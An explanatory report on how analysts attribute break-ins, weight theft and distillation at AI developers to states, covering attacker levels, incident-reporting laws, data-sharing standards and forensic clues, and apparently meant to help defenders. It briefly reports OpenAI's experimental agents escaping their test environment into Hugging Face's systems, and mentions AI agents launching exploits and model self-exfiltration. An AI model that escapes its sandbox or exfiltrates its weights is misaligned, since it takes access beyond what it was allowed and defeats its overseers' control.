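# Attributing intrusions and model theft at AI developers to states

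## What attribution means when an AI developer is attacked

In computer security, attribution is the judgement of who carried out or ordered an attack. Analysts work from traces on the victim's machines, records from network and cloud companies, what the attacker took, and sometimes intelligence they cannot publish. Their conclusion is a probability, and it seldom rests on a confession or an arrest. Attribution became pressing for AI developers in 2026, when several of them reported break-ins or mass copying and three US agencies publicly accused six Chinese AI companies of such copying.

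Wrongly blaming a state and failing to identify one both do harm. If a government blames another government for a criminal gang's attack, it sanctions the wrong party. If investigators instead treat a state's campaign (several incidents that one actor carries out for one purpose) as unrelated crimes, the companies targeted next get no warning.

### What attackers want, and how they get it

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has the file can run the model without the developer's monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, focuses on this file, in large part because of cost. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model was estimated to cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so. A thief would avoid the training cost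 and pay only to run the model. However, the weights of a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the best of its day, take up terabytes, which makes them harder to steal because a defender could notice a transfer of that size. It is also not obvious how a thief would earn money from them. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, by the commentator Banerjee, argues that a state such as Russia could not undercut OpenAI by selling public access, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale.

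Source code and training methods are smaller and harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some of that knowledge fits into a few lines of code or a short conversation.

Staff credentials give access to everything else, and they are also worth money themselves. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) summarises Google's November 2026 threat report, which describes criminals who break into cloud accounts to use the victim's paid access to AI models. In some cases they ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a day. Underground shops then resell the access.

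Lastly, in a distillation campaign, someone collects the model's answers on a large scale, without permission, to train another model on them.

Attackers reach these things by four routes. They can break into the developer's computers, typically with a stolen password or through an unpatched flaw. They can be insiders or recruit one. They can go through a supplier. Infosecurity Magazine's account of Google's September 2026 threat report describes a criminal group, which Google calls UNC6780, that planted malicious code in open-source software packages that AI developers install. Or they can use the same public interface as paying customers, without breaking in.

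Knowing how an attacker got in does not narrow the list of suspects much. North Korea, for instance, has IT workers apply for jobs at Western companies under false identities, so an insider may be working for a state. A malicious software package can hit ten AI developers in one week even if the attacker singled out none of them.

### Four questions that headlines run together

A headline such as "state hackers hit AI lab" answers four questions at once:

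1. Which machines did the attacker use?
2. Which people, or which group, operated them?
3. Did the same actor carry out other incidents?
4. Did a state stand behind the actor, and in what degree?

Identifying the machine, the people and their employer requires different evidence, and an investigation can make a lot of progress on one and none on the next. In an example from Google's November report, analysts found an exposed server running a set of AI agents that compared web applications before and after a security patch, worked out the flaw and attacked sites that had not yet installed the fix. The server also held stolen data and attack scripts, so the analysts could give a nearly complete account of that machine. Their evidence about the people was a configuration file with comments in Russian, and victim data that pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. The comments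 suggest that someone who writes Russian, or wanted to appear to, prepared the file. They are very weak evidence of that person's nationality and no evidence of who employed them.

The answers also don't have to come in order. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the February report from Google Threat Intelligence Group, describes an actor, UNC6418, that used Google's Gemini model to look up email addresses and shortly afterwards sent phishing messages to them. Google linked both activities to one actor but listed that actor as unattributed. In the same report, Google calls another group, UNC2970, a North Korean government-backed actor without naming any of its members.

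Keeping the questions apart matters for the arithmetic too. Suppose an analyst puts 85 per cent on each of three judgements, each on the assumption that the ones before it are right: that a certain group carried out incident A, that the group works for a state, and that the same group carried out incident B. The chance that the whole chain holds is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 61 per cent. Every link looks strong, and yet the chain fails in nearly two cases out of five. (The state might have ordered incident B through some other group, so 61 per cent is a floor for its involvement in B, given these numbers.)

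"State-linked" can mean anything from an actor whom a government knows about and tolerates to one whose operation the government ordered and ran, and press accounts tend to omit the difference. For example, UNC6508 is a group that targets AI research at North American institutions. Google wrote that the group's targeting was "aligned with the strategic interests of the People's Republic of China" (quoted in Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off for Cybercriminals*), but Infosecurity Magazine paraphrased this by calling the group "a Chinese nation-state actor".

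### The candidate culprits

Seven kinds of culprit cover the cases that have come up so far:

- A state service, that is, an intelligence agency or military unit whose own staff do the work.
- A state contractor, a private firm that works for a government. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* mentions one from Google's November report, a China-linked contractor with the code name LEAKY CASTLE.
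- A commercial rival that wants to catch up cheaply.
- A criminal group, which lives by extortion or by reselling what it takes.
- An insider acting alone, out of grievance, greed or conviction.
- A hobbyist or researcher. Google counts researchers among those who have tried to copy its models.
- Another company's AI agent. In July 2026 OpenAI's experimental agents got out of their test environment and into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, as Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* recounts.

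Real cases mix these categories. UNC6780 sells the AI credentials it collects to other criminals, so whoever broke in may be unrelated to whoever used the access. Contractors can have more than one customer. Google found one building a propaganda platform that it meant to sell both to its own government and to foreign clients, so identifying a contractor does not establish who paid for a particular job. An insider taking instructions from a foreign intelligence service may leave the same evidence at the office as one acting alone.

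### RAND's attackers

Much of the vocabulary for these threats comes from RAND's 2024 report, which draws on interviews with 32 experts, including national security officials and staff of frontier AI companies. The report lists 38 routes by which an attacker could reach a model's weights. It generally includes a route only if there is evidence that someone has used it in the real world, but it includes some based on expert testimony. The routes fall into nine categories: running unauthorised code, using existing credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing the main security system, AI-specific attacks, gaining substantial access to data or networks, physical entry, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence, which covers bribing, deceiving or coercing staff.

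RAND then sorted attacking operations into five levels of "operational capacity". Each has a rough ceiling:

| Level | Kind of operation | People, time and budget, at most about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One capable person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional, opportunistic efforts | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million |
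| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with a state's resources to draw on |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion |

The levels are points on a continuum. RAND's experts estimated how feasible each route was for each level, and the published scores are a rough average of their opinions.

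RAND designed the scale to help defenders decide whom to protect themselves against. It only partly helps investigators identify the culprit from the operation. They can rule out amateurs if a theft plainly needed level 4 resources, but they can't rule out anyone if it needed only level 1 resources, because a state service can send a simple phishing email too.

AI tools are weakening even the inference that works, from an attacker's skill to the attacker's identity. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) expects more actors, "from lone wolves to organized entities", to mount more sophisticated attacks with AI. Google's September report describes a criminal group that planned, built and ran a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. In February, Google had observed that language models largely remove the clumsy grammar that once helped people recognise foreign phishing. The budgets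 in the table date from 2024 and probably buy much more now, so skill is a weaker clue to the culprit than it was when RAND's experts gave their scores.

No later work has replaced the five attacker levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep them and extend the framework to training methods, with 44 routes instead of 38. Their experts rated human intelligence and other non-technical routes as highly feasible at every level from 1 to 5, so an investigator can infer almost nothing about a recipient's resources from the fact that a member of staff leaked methods to them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns RAND's highest security level, meant to withstand level 5 operations, into a standard for data centres, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for such a building.

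### Words for probability, and a separate word for confidence

"Probably", "we believe" and "likely" mean different things to different readers. The US intelligence agencies try to fix this with Intelligence Community Directive 203, which ties each expression to a range:

| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
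| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

On this scale each judgement in the 85 per cent example is "very likely", and the chain of three is merely "likely".

Confidence is separate from probability and grades the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement, usually as low, moderate or high. Two analysts might both put the chance that a state service ordered a theft at 65 per cent, and both should then write "likely". One has complete server logs, the malware and a year of observation of the group, but this evidence is mixed. The other has a single network address and a general sense of who would want the weights. Another log file would hardly change the first analyst's estimate but might move the second's to 20 or 95 per cent, so anyone deciding whether to act now or wait a month needs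 to know the confidence level as well as the probability. Directive 203 tells analysts not to put the two in the same sentence, because readers might confuse them.

Companies don't have to follow such a rule. In its November report, Google "assesses with high confidence" that influence operators have gone from testing language models to using them routinely. The phrase describes the strength of the evidence without giving a probability. Many readers will take it to mean "almost certain", and they may be right, but the wording does not commit Google to that.

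### The public record to December 2026

Google is the most consistent public source on the general trend because its threat intelligence group reports every few months, drawing on Google's own products and the incident work of Mandiant, its security consultancy. Google is also an interested party, since it develops frontier models, faces attacks itself, and sells protection against them.

Google reported in February 2026 that during 2025 it had observed no direct attacks on frontier models by the state-backed and propaganda groups it tracks. It had frequently seen private companies and researchers around the world copying models through the public interface. One such operation used more than 100,000 prompts, and Google said its systems had caught it in real time.

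By September Google was reporting that a range of actors, from state espionage groups to extortion gangs, had increasingly targeted proprietary AI research and models in the second quarter of 2026. ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* describes one case from the report, in which extortionists stole AI research data and an organisation's own models along with its pharmaceutical research. Copying had also grown, with a single operation against Google's models using more than 100 million prompts, a thousand times the February figure. Attackers were spreading their queries over thousands of stolen credentials and fraudulent accounts.

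The two statements cover different things, so they do not show that state attacks began between February and September. The February statement covers direct attacks on frontier models by groups Google already tracks. The September statement includes hospitals, universities and military institutes that do their own AI work, and it groups criminals and spies in the same trend. It does not report that a state took a frontier model's weights. Because of the extortion cases, model theft alone is also no longer much evidence of state involvement.

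eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026) reports that, according to the security vendor CrowdStrike, China-linked hackers carried out more than 58 per cent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies. This figure covers only intrusions that CrowdStrike had already judged to be state-sponsored, so an AI developer cannot use it to estimate how likely it is that a state was behind a new, unexplained break-in.

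As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently: a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both seem to have leaked through people who had received the files legitimately. The absence of a confirmed state theft is some, but not strong, evidence that such thefts are rare. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice, and a company that does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet. A government that learned of the theft through its own spying would also have reasons not to disclose it.

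## Collecting and merging incident reports

An analyst needs a list of break-ins to judge whether any are related, but no public body keeps a complete one. The law requires some developers to report some incidents, and voluntary schemes and journalists add others. Almost all of these sources omit failed attempts, which can reveal as much about an attacker as successful ones.

### What the law makes developers report

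California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, these incidents include "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights, but only if this "results in death or bodily injury". Developers therefore don't have to report a theft of weights that injures nobody, or a failed attempt.

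The definition also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", but only where a frontier model itself gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes control, or carries out an attack or theft without meaningful human oversight. Such harm can mean more than $1 billion of lost property, and a frontier model's weights might be worth that much. This part of the definition might therefore cover a theft by a runaway AI agent, but it does not cover a theft by people.

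Legislators chose the narrow wording in SB 53. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments limited some incident categories to those that actually result in harm. There is a case for this, since SB 53 is a public safety law and an emergency office has little use for a stream of reports of corporate break-ins. But if stolen weights led to an injury, it would probably happen months after the theft, when many of the logs would be gone.

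New York nearly adopted a broader rule. The first version of its RAISE Act, on the New York State Senate's website, covered "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of weights if the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Theft of weights was still on the list when the governor signed the act in December 2025, as the legal news site National Law Review noted at the time. An amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) then replaced the list with California's, including the death-or-injury test. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days, from when they determine or have good reason to believe that it has occurred. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the act's effective date. Even the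 original wording would probably have missed a blocked theft, because it covered theft and access but not attempts.

The EU comes closest to requiring developers to report theft itself. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and a voluntary code of practice offers one way to comply. The code, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, gives signatories five days to report "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights". Its glossary defines exfiltration as "access or transfer", so signatories would have to report an intruder who opened the weights file without copying it.

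A company's lawyers could contest this reading. Where the AI Act defines a term, its definition overrides the code's, and the Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Theft of weights is not on that list unless losing them counts as serious harm to property. A failed theft is at most a "near miss" under the code. Signatories report near misses only as part of a pattern connected to an actual serious incident, and they can leave the pattern out of the first report.

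The remaining law is the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which still lacks the rule that will put it into effect. Companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, would have to report incidents to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), a reportable incident is a substantial one that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority, the integrity, confidentiality, or availability" of information. A blocked theft would not count because it jeopardises nothing. A completed theft of weights probably would, even if no one was injured, because it looks like a substantial loss of confidentiality. The White House began reviewing the final rule on 1 October 2026 and, as MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*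 (2026) reports, was still reviewing it on 11 November, so the final scope is unknown.

| Rule | Report to, and deadline | Weights stolen, nobody hurt | Theft blocked | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California Office of Emergency Services, 15 days | No report | No report | In force |
| RAISE Act | New York Department of Financial Services, 72 hours | No report | No report | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
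| EU AI Act and code | AI Office, 5 days | Report, on the code's wording | Only as a pattern attached to another incident | In force; the code is voluntary |
| CIRCIA | CISA, 72 hours | Probably a report, if the rule covers the developer | No report | Final rule under review |

Even a mandatory report may be of little use to an analyst. California and New York require reports to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Neither state requires network addresses, malicious files or account names, which could link one incident to another. Both exempt the reports from public-records laws and will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. The EU code requires more, including the chain of events and, later, a root cause analysis.

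### Voluntary channels

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to frontier AI. Members share this information only with each other, so outsiders cannot tell how many intrusions it has covered, if any.

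Many industries also have an information sharing and analysis centre, where competitors share warnings. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan proposed one for AI under the Department of Homeland Security. A year later, *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) was still arguing for an AI threat fusion centre.

In the meantime the US government set up Gold Eagle, a clearing house for reports of software flaws that AI models have found. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it together. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes its job as checking the reports, removing duplicates and speeding up repairs. The companies involved include developers of open-source models, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. This work helps defenders, but a software flaw is not an incident,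 and an analyst could learn from a Gold Eagle entry that a flaw existed but not who had exploited it.

A private proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), comes closer to what attribution needs. An alliance of more than 120 technology organisations, brought together by the chip company Nvidia, published plans for it in August 2026. SAFE's principles include confidential reporting of incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. However, SAFE is mainly about AI agents that misbehave, and its backers are still asking for help with the guidelines.

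Developers can also report incidents directly to the FBI or to CISA, which launched a more detailed voluntary form on 9 November 2026. The form describes attackers' behaviour using terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. MeriTalk reports that CISA wants to use this common vocabulary to connect incidents that would otherwise look unrelated. In their September 2026 joint advisory on distillation campaigns, the NSA, CISA and the FBI also called for sharing between companies. On 12 November, a US government task force discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share security information, but EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays Reuters, mentions no decision.

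### The 2023 breach at OpenAI

In July 2024 the New York Times reported that an intruder had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The intruder took details about the design of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI because, according to the newspaper, they believed the intruder had taken no customer or partner information and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

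They may well have been right, since lone hackers do break into company chat systems, but nobody outside OpenAI could check.

Without a report from OpenAI, even a pooled record kept at the time would have lacked the traces, such as the address the intruder connected from and the account they used. Other developers could not have searched their own logs for the same address, and agencies could not have compared the traces with what they knew about foreign intelligence services. By the time the story came out, more than a year later, many companies would have deleted logs that old. The record would also have undercounted the 2023 incidents at AI developers by one.

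Sending in only its conclusion would have helped little, even if OpenAI had done so. Later analysts who read "private individual, no state link" would probably leave the case out of any series of incidents they were testing, based on a judgement they could not examine.

The risk of hiding a state case also grows as more companies keep quiet. Suppose ten developers each keep quiet about one intrusion, and each is 90 per cent sure that no state was behind it. If the 90 per cent is well judged and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. That leaves a chance of about 65 per cent that they have hidden at least one state case, even though each decision looks reasonable by itself.

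OpenAI could probably make the same choice today. The intruder took no weights and injured nobody, so neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would apply. The EU code is a poor fit for a forum breach that involved no model. CIRCIA might cover the case once it is in force, if stolen design details amount to a substantial loss of confidentiality.

### An invented series

The following series of reports is invented because real cases have too many gaps to use in calculations. Over six months, four developers, A to D, file eight reports describing seven incidents.

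| Incident | Month | Developer | What happened | Did the attacker get in? | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | Phishing emails to inference engineers, the staff who run finished models, install a loader (a small program that fetches more malware) signed with a certificate | Yes | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | B | Phishing emails to inference engineers install the same loader, signed with the same certificate | Yes | 1 |
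| 3 | 3 | C | Staff install a poisoned open-source software package | Yes | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | D | Staff install the same poisoned package | Yes | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | B | Someone uses the valid account of a contractor from a staffing firm to read the storage that holds the weights | Yes | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | A | Someone tries to get in through the same staffing firm, and A blocks the attempt | No | 1 |
| 7 | 6 | D | Fake recruiters approach staff | Not as far as D knows | 1 |

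No developer knows of more than two incidents before the reports are merged. Developer A, for example, can't know that the staffing firm involved in the blocked attempt there had already supplied the account used at Developer B.

If developers reported only what the law requires, the record would be nearly empty. Nobody was killed or injured, so California and New York would receive no reports. B would report incident 5 to the AI Office if B had signed the code and accepted that the person behind the account was an unauthorised actor. Incident 6 would still be missing, because it was a near miss at A, and A had no serious incident to attach it to. CIRCIA might require reports of some of incidents 1 to 5, depending on how much damage each did.

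### From eight reports to one record

The analyst starts by putting the reports into a common format, usually STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard from the consortium OASIS. STIX breaks a report into separate objects, such as a file, a piece of malware, a victim or a suspected actor, and records the relationships between them. A's report becomes a set of linked objects for the email, the loader, the certificate and the victim. When B's report arrives, the analyst can see at once that both victims are linked to the same loader and certificate, which is easy to miss in two long documents by different security teams. Once the record is in order, the analyst can assess how much the shared certificate proves.

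Each item also needs a marking showing how far recipients may pass it on. The Traffic Light Protocol, maintained by the incident-response association FIRST, has four labels. RED restricts information to the people who received it, and AMBER to their organisation and its clients who need to know. A stricter form of AMBER excludes the clients. GREEN allows sharing within the wider security community, and CLEAR allows publication. If A marks its whole report RED, nobody can compare the loader with B's. STIX lets A mark each object separately, so A can share the loader's file fingerprint as GREEN and keep the engineers' names RED.

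The analyst next looks for duplicate reports. B's security team reported incident 5 in the week it found the access. B's lawyers reported it again three weeks later and dated it from the first suspicious login instead of the discovery. Because the two reports give different dates and describe the account in different words, a hurried analyst could record them as two separate reads of B's weight storage. That would inflate the incident count and make the attacker look more persistent than the evidence warrants. To catch the duplicate, the analyst compares the victim, affected system, account and overall time window, then links the two reports to one incident. The analyst should keep both reports because the difference in dates may matter later.

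The opposite mistake is to merge separate incidents. Incidents 3 and 4 involve the same package in the same month, but C and D are two victims, and the attacker may have done different things after getting in. The EU code makes this mistake easier by letting a signatory put several similar incidents into one report. A list compiled from news stories could make the first mistake and count one Google finding twice, because Help Net Security and NTN24 both wrote about Google's November threat report.

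A record will include few failed attempts unless its compilers decide to collect them, because no law reliably requires companies to report them and companies seldom publish them. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs made a similar point about AI agents in Infosecurity Magazine. He said that an agent that tests a boundary and fails "never gets published", though other companies could learn most from such near misses. In the invented series, incident 6 is the only sign that anyone used the staffing firm against more than one developer. Without it, incident 5 looks like the act of one dishonest contractor. A record of successes alone also makes attackers look more skilled than they are. But automated scans hit every company's servers all day, and a record that included them all would be useless. A workable rule is to log a failed attempt if the attacker singled out particular staff, a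 supplier's accounts or the systems that hold models.

Finally, the record should keep evidence apart from opinion. "The loader connected to this address at 03:12 UTC" is evidence, and the analyst should store the original log with a cryptographic hash that would expose any later change. "We think this was a foreign intelligence service" is B's opinion, and should be recorded with B's name, the date and the reasons. Analysts can record this distinction in STIX, which has separate objects for observed data, notes and one party's opinion of another's claim. Each company should also write down its own view before reading anyone else's. If B blames a certain country in month 2, and A reads this before writing its assessment in month 5, the record will show two companies agreeing even though only B's judgement was independent.

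### Why companies hold back

After a break-in, companies often hire forensic investigators through their lawyers, hoping that legal privilege will keep the findings out of later lawsuits. But in 2020 a US court ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it the security firm Mandiant's report on the bank's 2019 breach. Sharing a report with a rival or an agency may weaken a company's claim to privilege further, so cautious lawyers advise against it.

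Sharing incident reports raises competition law concerns because AI developers are direct rivals. To compare suspicious accounts, they may have to tell each other who their customers are and how much each one uses the service. A regulator could question such an exchange even if the companies only meant to catch thieves.

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces both risks. Companies that share threat data under the act keep their privilege and trade-secret protection and face no antitrust liability for exchanging it, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). Public-records laws do not apply to the data, and federal agencies may use it only for cybersecurity.

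But companies can't count on the act lasting into next year. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that it lapsed during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again early in 2026, and names Senator Rand Paul's free speech concerns as the main obstacle to a long renewal. Congress has since extended it only to 11 December 2026. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035, but the Senate had not begun floor debate on its own version by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026).

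The act is also poorly suited to distillation. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that solely violates a consumer's terms of service or licence. Someone who copies a model's answers through ordinary paid accounts may be doing only that, so the act might not protect developers who then compare account lists. It would probably apply if the person used stolen credentials.

Developers also have a reputational reason to keep quiet about a break-in, since admitting to one may lose them customers and invite regulators. But a developer that wants tighter export controls on China, or more government help with security, has a reason to publicise a Chinese case and to say less about a dishonest contractor.

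### What gets published

Security companies, whose reports make up much of the public record, have commercial interests. *A Tale of Two Cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2021) compared public threat reports by commercial firms with those of independent research centres. The firms concentrated on sophisticated attacks against prominent victims and neglected attacks on civil society groups, which cannot afford expensive protection. The paper argues that the firms' reports serve as advertising as much as intelligence.

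The same selection could make theft from AI developers look more state-driven than it is, even if every published report is accurate. Suppose states are behind 20 of 100 intrusions. If security firms publish half of the state cases and a tenth of the others, readers see 10 state cases and 8 others, and conclude that states are behind 56 per cent of intrusions when the true figure is 20 per cent. Cases at small developers and university laboratories without a security contract would be the most likely to be missing from the published reports.

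The bias could also run the other way, with some state cases missing from the lists. A government may ask a victim to keep quiet while it monitors a foreign intelligence service, and the most skilful state thefts may leave no evidence. Analysts therefore have to check how cases get onto each list, and should not apply the same correction to all of them.

### Estimating what no list contains

When two lists cover the same field, their overlap gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, then catch a second batch and count how many are marked. If most are, the first catch must have taken a large share of the fish in the lake.

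Suppose one list has 12 incidents at AI developers, another has 10, and 4 appear on both. The analyst has then seen 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different incidents. The second list caught 4 of the 12 on the first, which is a third. If it also caught a third of all incidents, its 10 entries imply a total of 30. This simple calculation tends to run high when the numbers are small, so statisticians prefer a corrected version:

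(12 + 1) × (10 + 1) / (4 + 1) − 1 = 27.6

The estimate is therefore about 28 incidents, about 10 of which appear on neither list. The usual formula gives a standard error of nearly 7, so the data are consistent with any total from the 18 already seen to about 41.

A bigger problem is that the method assumes the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Incident lists seldom are, because noisy incidents, such as those with an extortion note, tend to reach every list and quiet ones tend to reach none. Suppose there were really 60 incidents, 20 noisy and 40 quiet. The first list picks up half of the noisy ones and the second 40 per cent, and each picks up 5 per cent of the quiet ones. On average, the first list has 10 + 2 = 12 entries, the second has 8 + 2 = 10, and about 4 appear on both. These are the same numbers as before,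 so the formula again gives 28, less than half the true total. State espionage is usually quiet, so it would be overrepresented among the missing cases.

The estimate can also come out too high if incidents on one list are less likely to appear on the other. SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, and CIRCIA has exceptions for companies that report to certain other federal agencies. Under such arrangements a developer files only one report, so its incident appears on only one list. Poor matching also raises the estimate. If the analyst fails to recognise two of the four shared incidents, the overlap falls to 2 and the estimate rises from 28 to about 47.

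With three or more lists, statisticians can model some of the dependence between them, but they still need to know which entries describe the same incident. The yearly reports from California and New York will not help with that, because both states will anonymise and aggregate the information before publishing it. No number of lists can account for thefts that no victim noticed. The estimate of 28 covers only incidents that had some chance of reaching a list, so it is safer to treat it as too low unless there is evidence that incidents on one list are less likely to appear on another.

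## Evidence left by a single intrusion

Once the incidents are in one record, the analyst can examine each for clues to the intruder. The clues vary widely in value. An email address that an attacker has reused may be almost enough to identify them, while a time zone can fit more than a billion people. Some of the best clues disappear within weeks.

| Evidence | How investigators get it | How distinctive it is | How easily others share or fake it | How long it lasts |
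|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network infrastructure: addresses, domains, servers | Firewall and cloud logs, hosting companies, scans of the internet | High if one group runs the server, low for a rented or hijacked device | Easily shared | Days to months |
| Malicious software | Copies from disk or memory | High for private code, low for tools on sale or open to all | Others can buy, steal or copy it | Years once someone has a sample |
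| Stolen or purchased identities | Login, registration and payment records | High for a private mailbox, low for a resold password | Criminals resell them routinely | Months to years |
| Working hours | Times of logins and commands | Low | Easily faked | As long as the logs |
| Language | Comments in code, file settings, messages | Low | Very easily faked | As long as the files |
| Choice of target | Victims' reports, lists of phishing recipients | Low to moderate | Costly to fake, but many actors want the same things | Years |
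| What the intruder searched for | Search, file and command logs | Moderate for motive, low for identity | Fairly costly to fake | Weeks to a year |

These lifetimes are approximate because they depend on what each company logs and how long it keeps the logs. Skilled intruders also delete logs, and Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) has a chapter on protecting logs from them.

### Machines, malware and accounts

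A network address leads to a machine, which often belongs to another victim. In October 2024 Microsoft described a network of hijacked devices, called Quad7 or CovertNetwork-1658, that guessed Microsoft customers' passwords. Up to 8,000 devices were active at a time, and about a fifth of them guessed passwords, according to SC Media's *Microsoft credentials pilfered by APT Storm via botnet spray-and-pray router attack*. Several Chinese groups, including Storm-0940, then used the passwords, according to Security Magazine's *Chinese threat actor exploits credentials from password spray attacks*. An analyst who traced a break-in to Quad7 would have had as much reason to suspect the other groups as Storm-0940.

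Attackers can also work from a legitimate company's addresses. In the six-hour credential theft that Google described in September 2026, the attacker operated from inside the first victim's cloud, so the attacks on the other victims came from that company's addresses. The attacker's AI agents also switched addresses by themselves, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Known addresses also become outdated when attackers change providers. The security firm Huntress tracked a group of password guessers who moved to a new hosting provider and, by July 2026, were back to roughly 1.5 million attempted logins a day, according to its *No (Bad) CAP*. A blocklist of the old provider's addresses would have missed all the attempts from the new one.

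Malicious software remains useful as evidence for years, because security companies keep samples and can compare new finds with them. A match with code that only one group has used is strong evidence, much stronger than a match with code that is for sale. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* describes a Chinese start-up of about ten people that sold hacking software for 300,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $44,500 to $74,000). It had at least four hacking groups as customers, each with its own campaigns. The activity of one customer overlaps with that of Mustang Panda, a group that the US Justice Department says the Chinese government backs. If the four groups were equally active, an investigator who found the software on a victim's systems and knew only about the Mustang Panda overlap would blame the wrong group most of the time.

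The certificate on the loader in incidents 1 and 2 of the invented series is a better clue than the loader alone. Attackers need the certificate's private key to sign a file, so two groups are unlikely to use the same certificate by chance. But criminals sell keys, and some will sign other people's files for a fee.

Accounts created by the attacker can be the most revealing trace. OpenAI's *Phishing and scripting support* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with that of two publicly reported hacking groups. In at least one case, the email address behind an account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. People rarely share a mailbox with strangers, so this ties the account to the phishing more firmly than use of a common tool would.

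When an intruder uses a stolen account, the log shows the victim's name. Help Net Security reports that Google found a criminal server managing more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and similar secrets. If the server's owner sold the same key to five buyers, all five would appear in the logs as the same legitimate customer.

### Hours, language and aims

To estimate where an intruder lives, analysts plot the times of typed commands. A daily block of eight or nine hours, with a lunch break and free weekends, suggests an office job, and its position on the clock suggests a time zone. A block that fits nine to six in China also fits Taiwan, Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia. A single intrusion may yield only a dozen sessions, which is too few to tell an office worker in one zone from someone working at night in another. Attackers can also work a late shift or schedule their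 commands.

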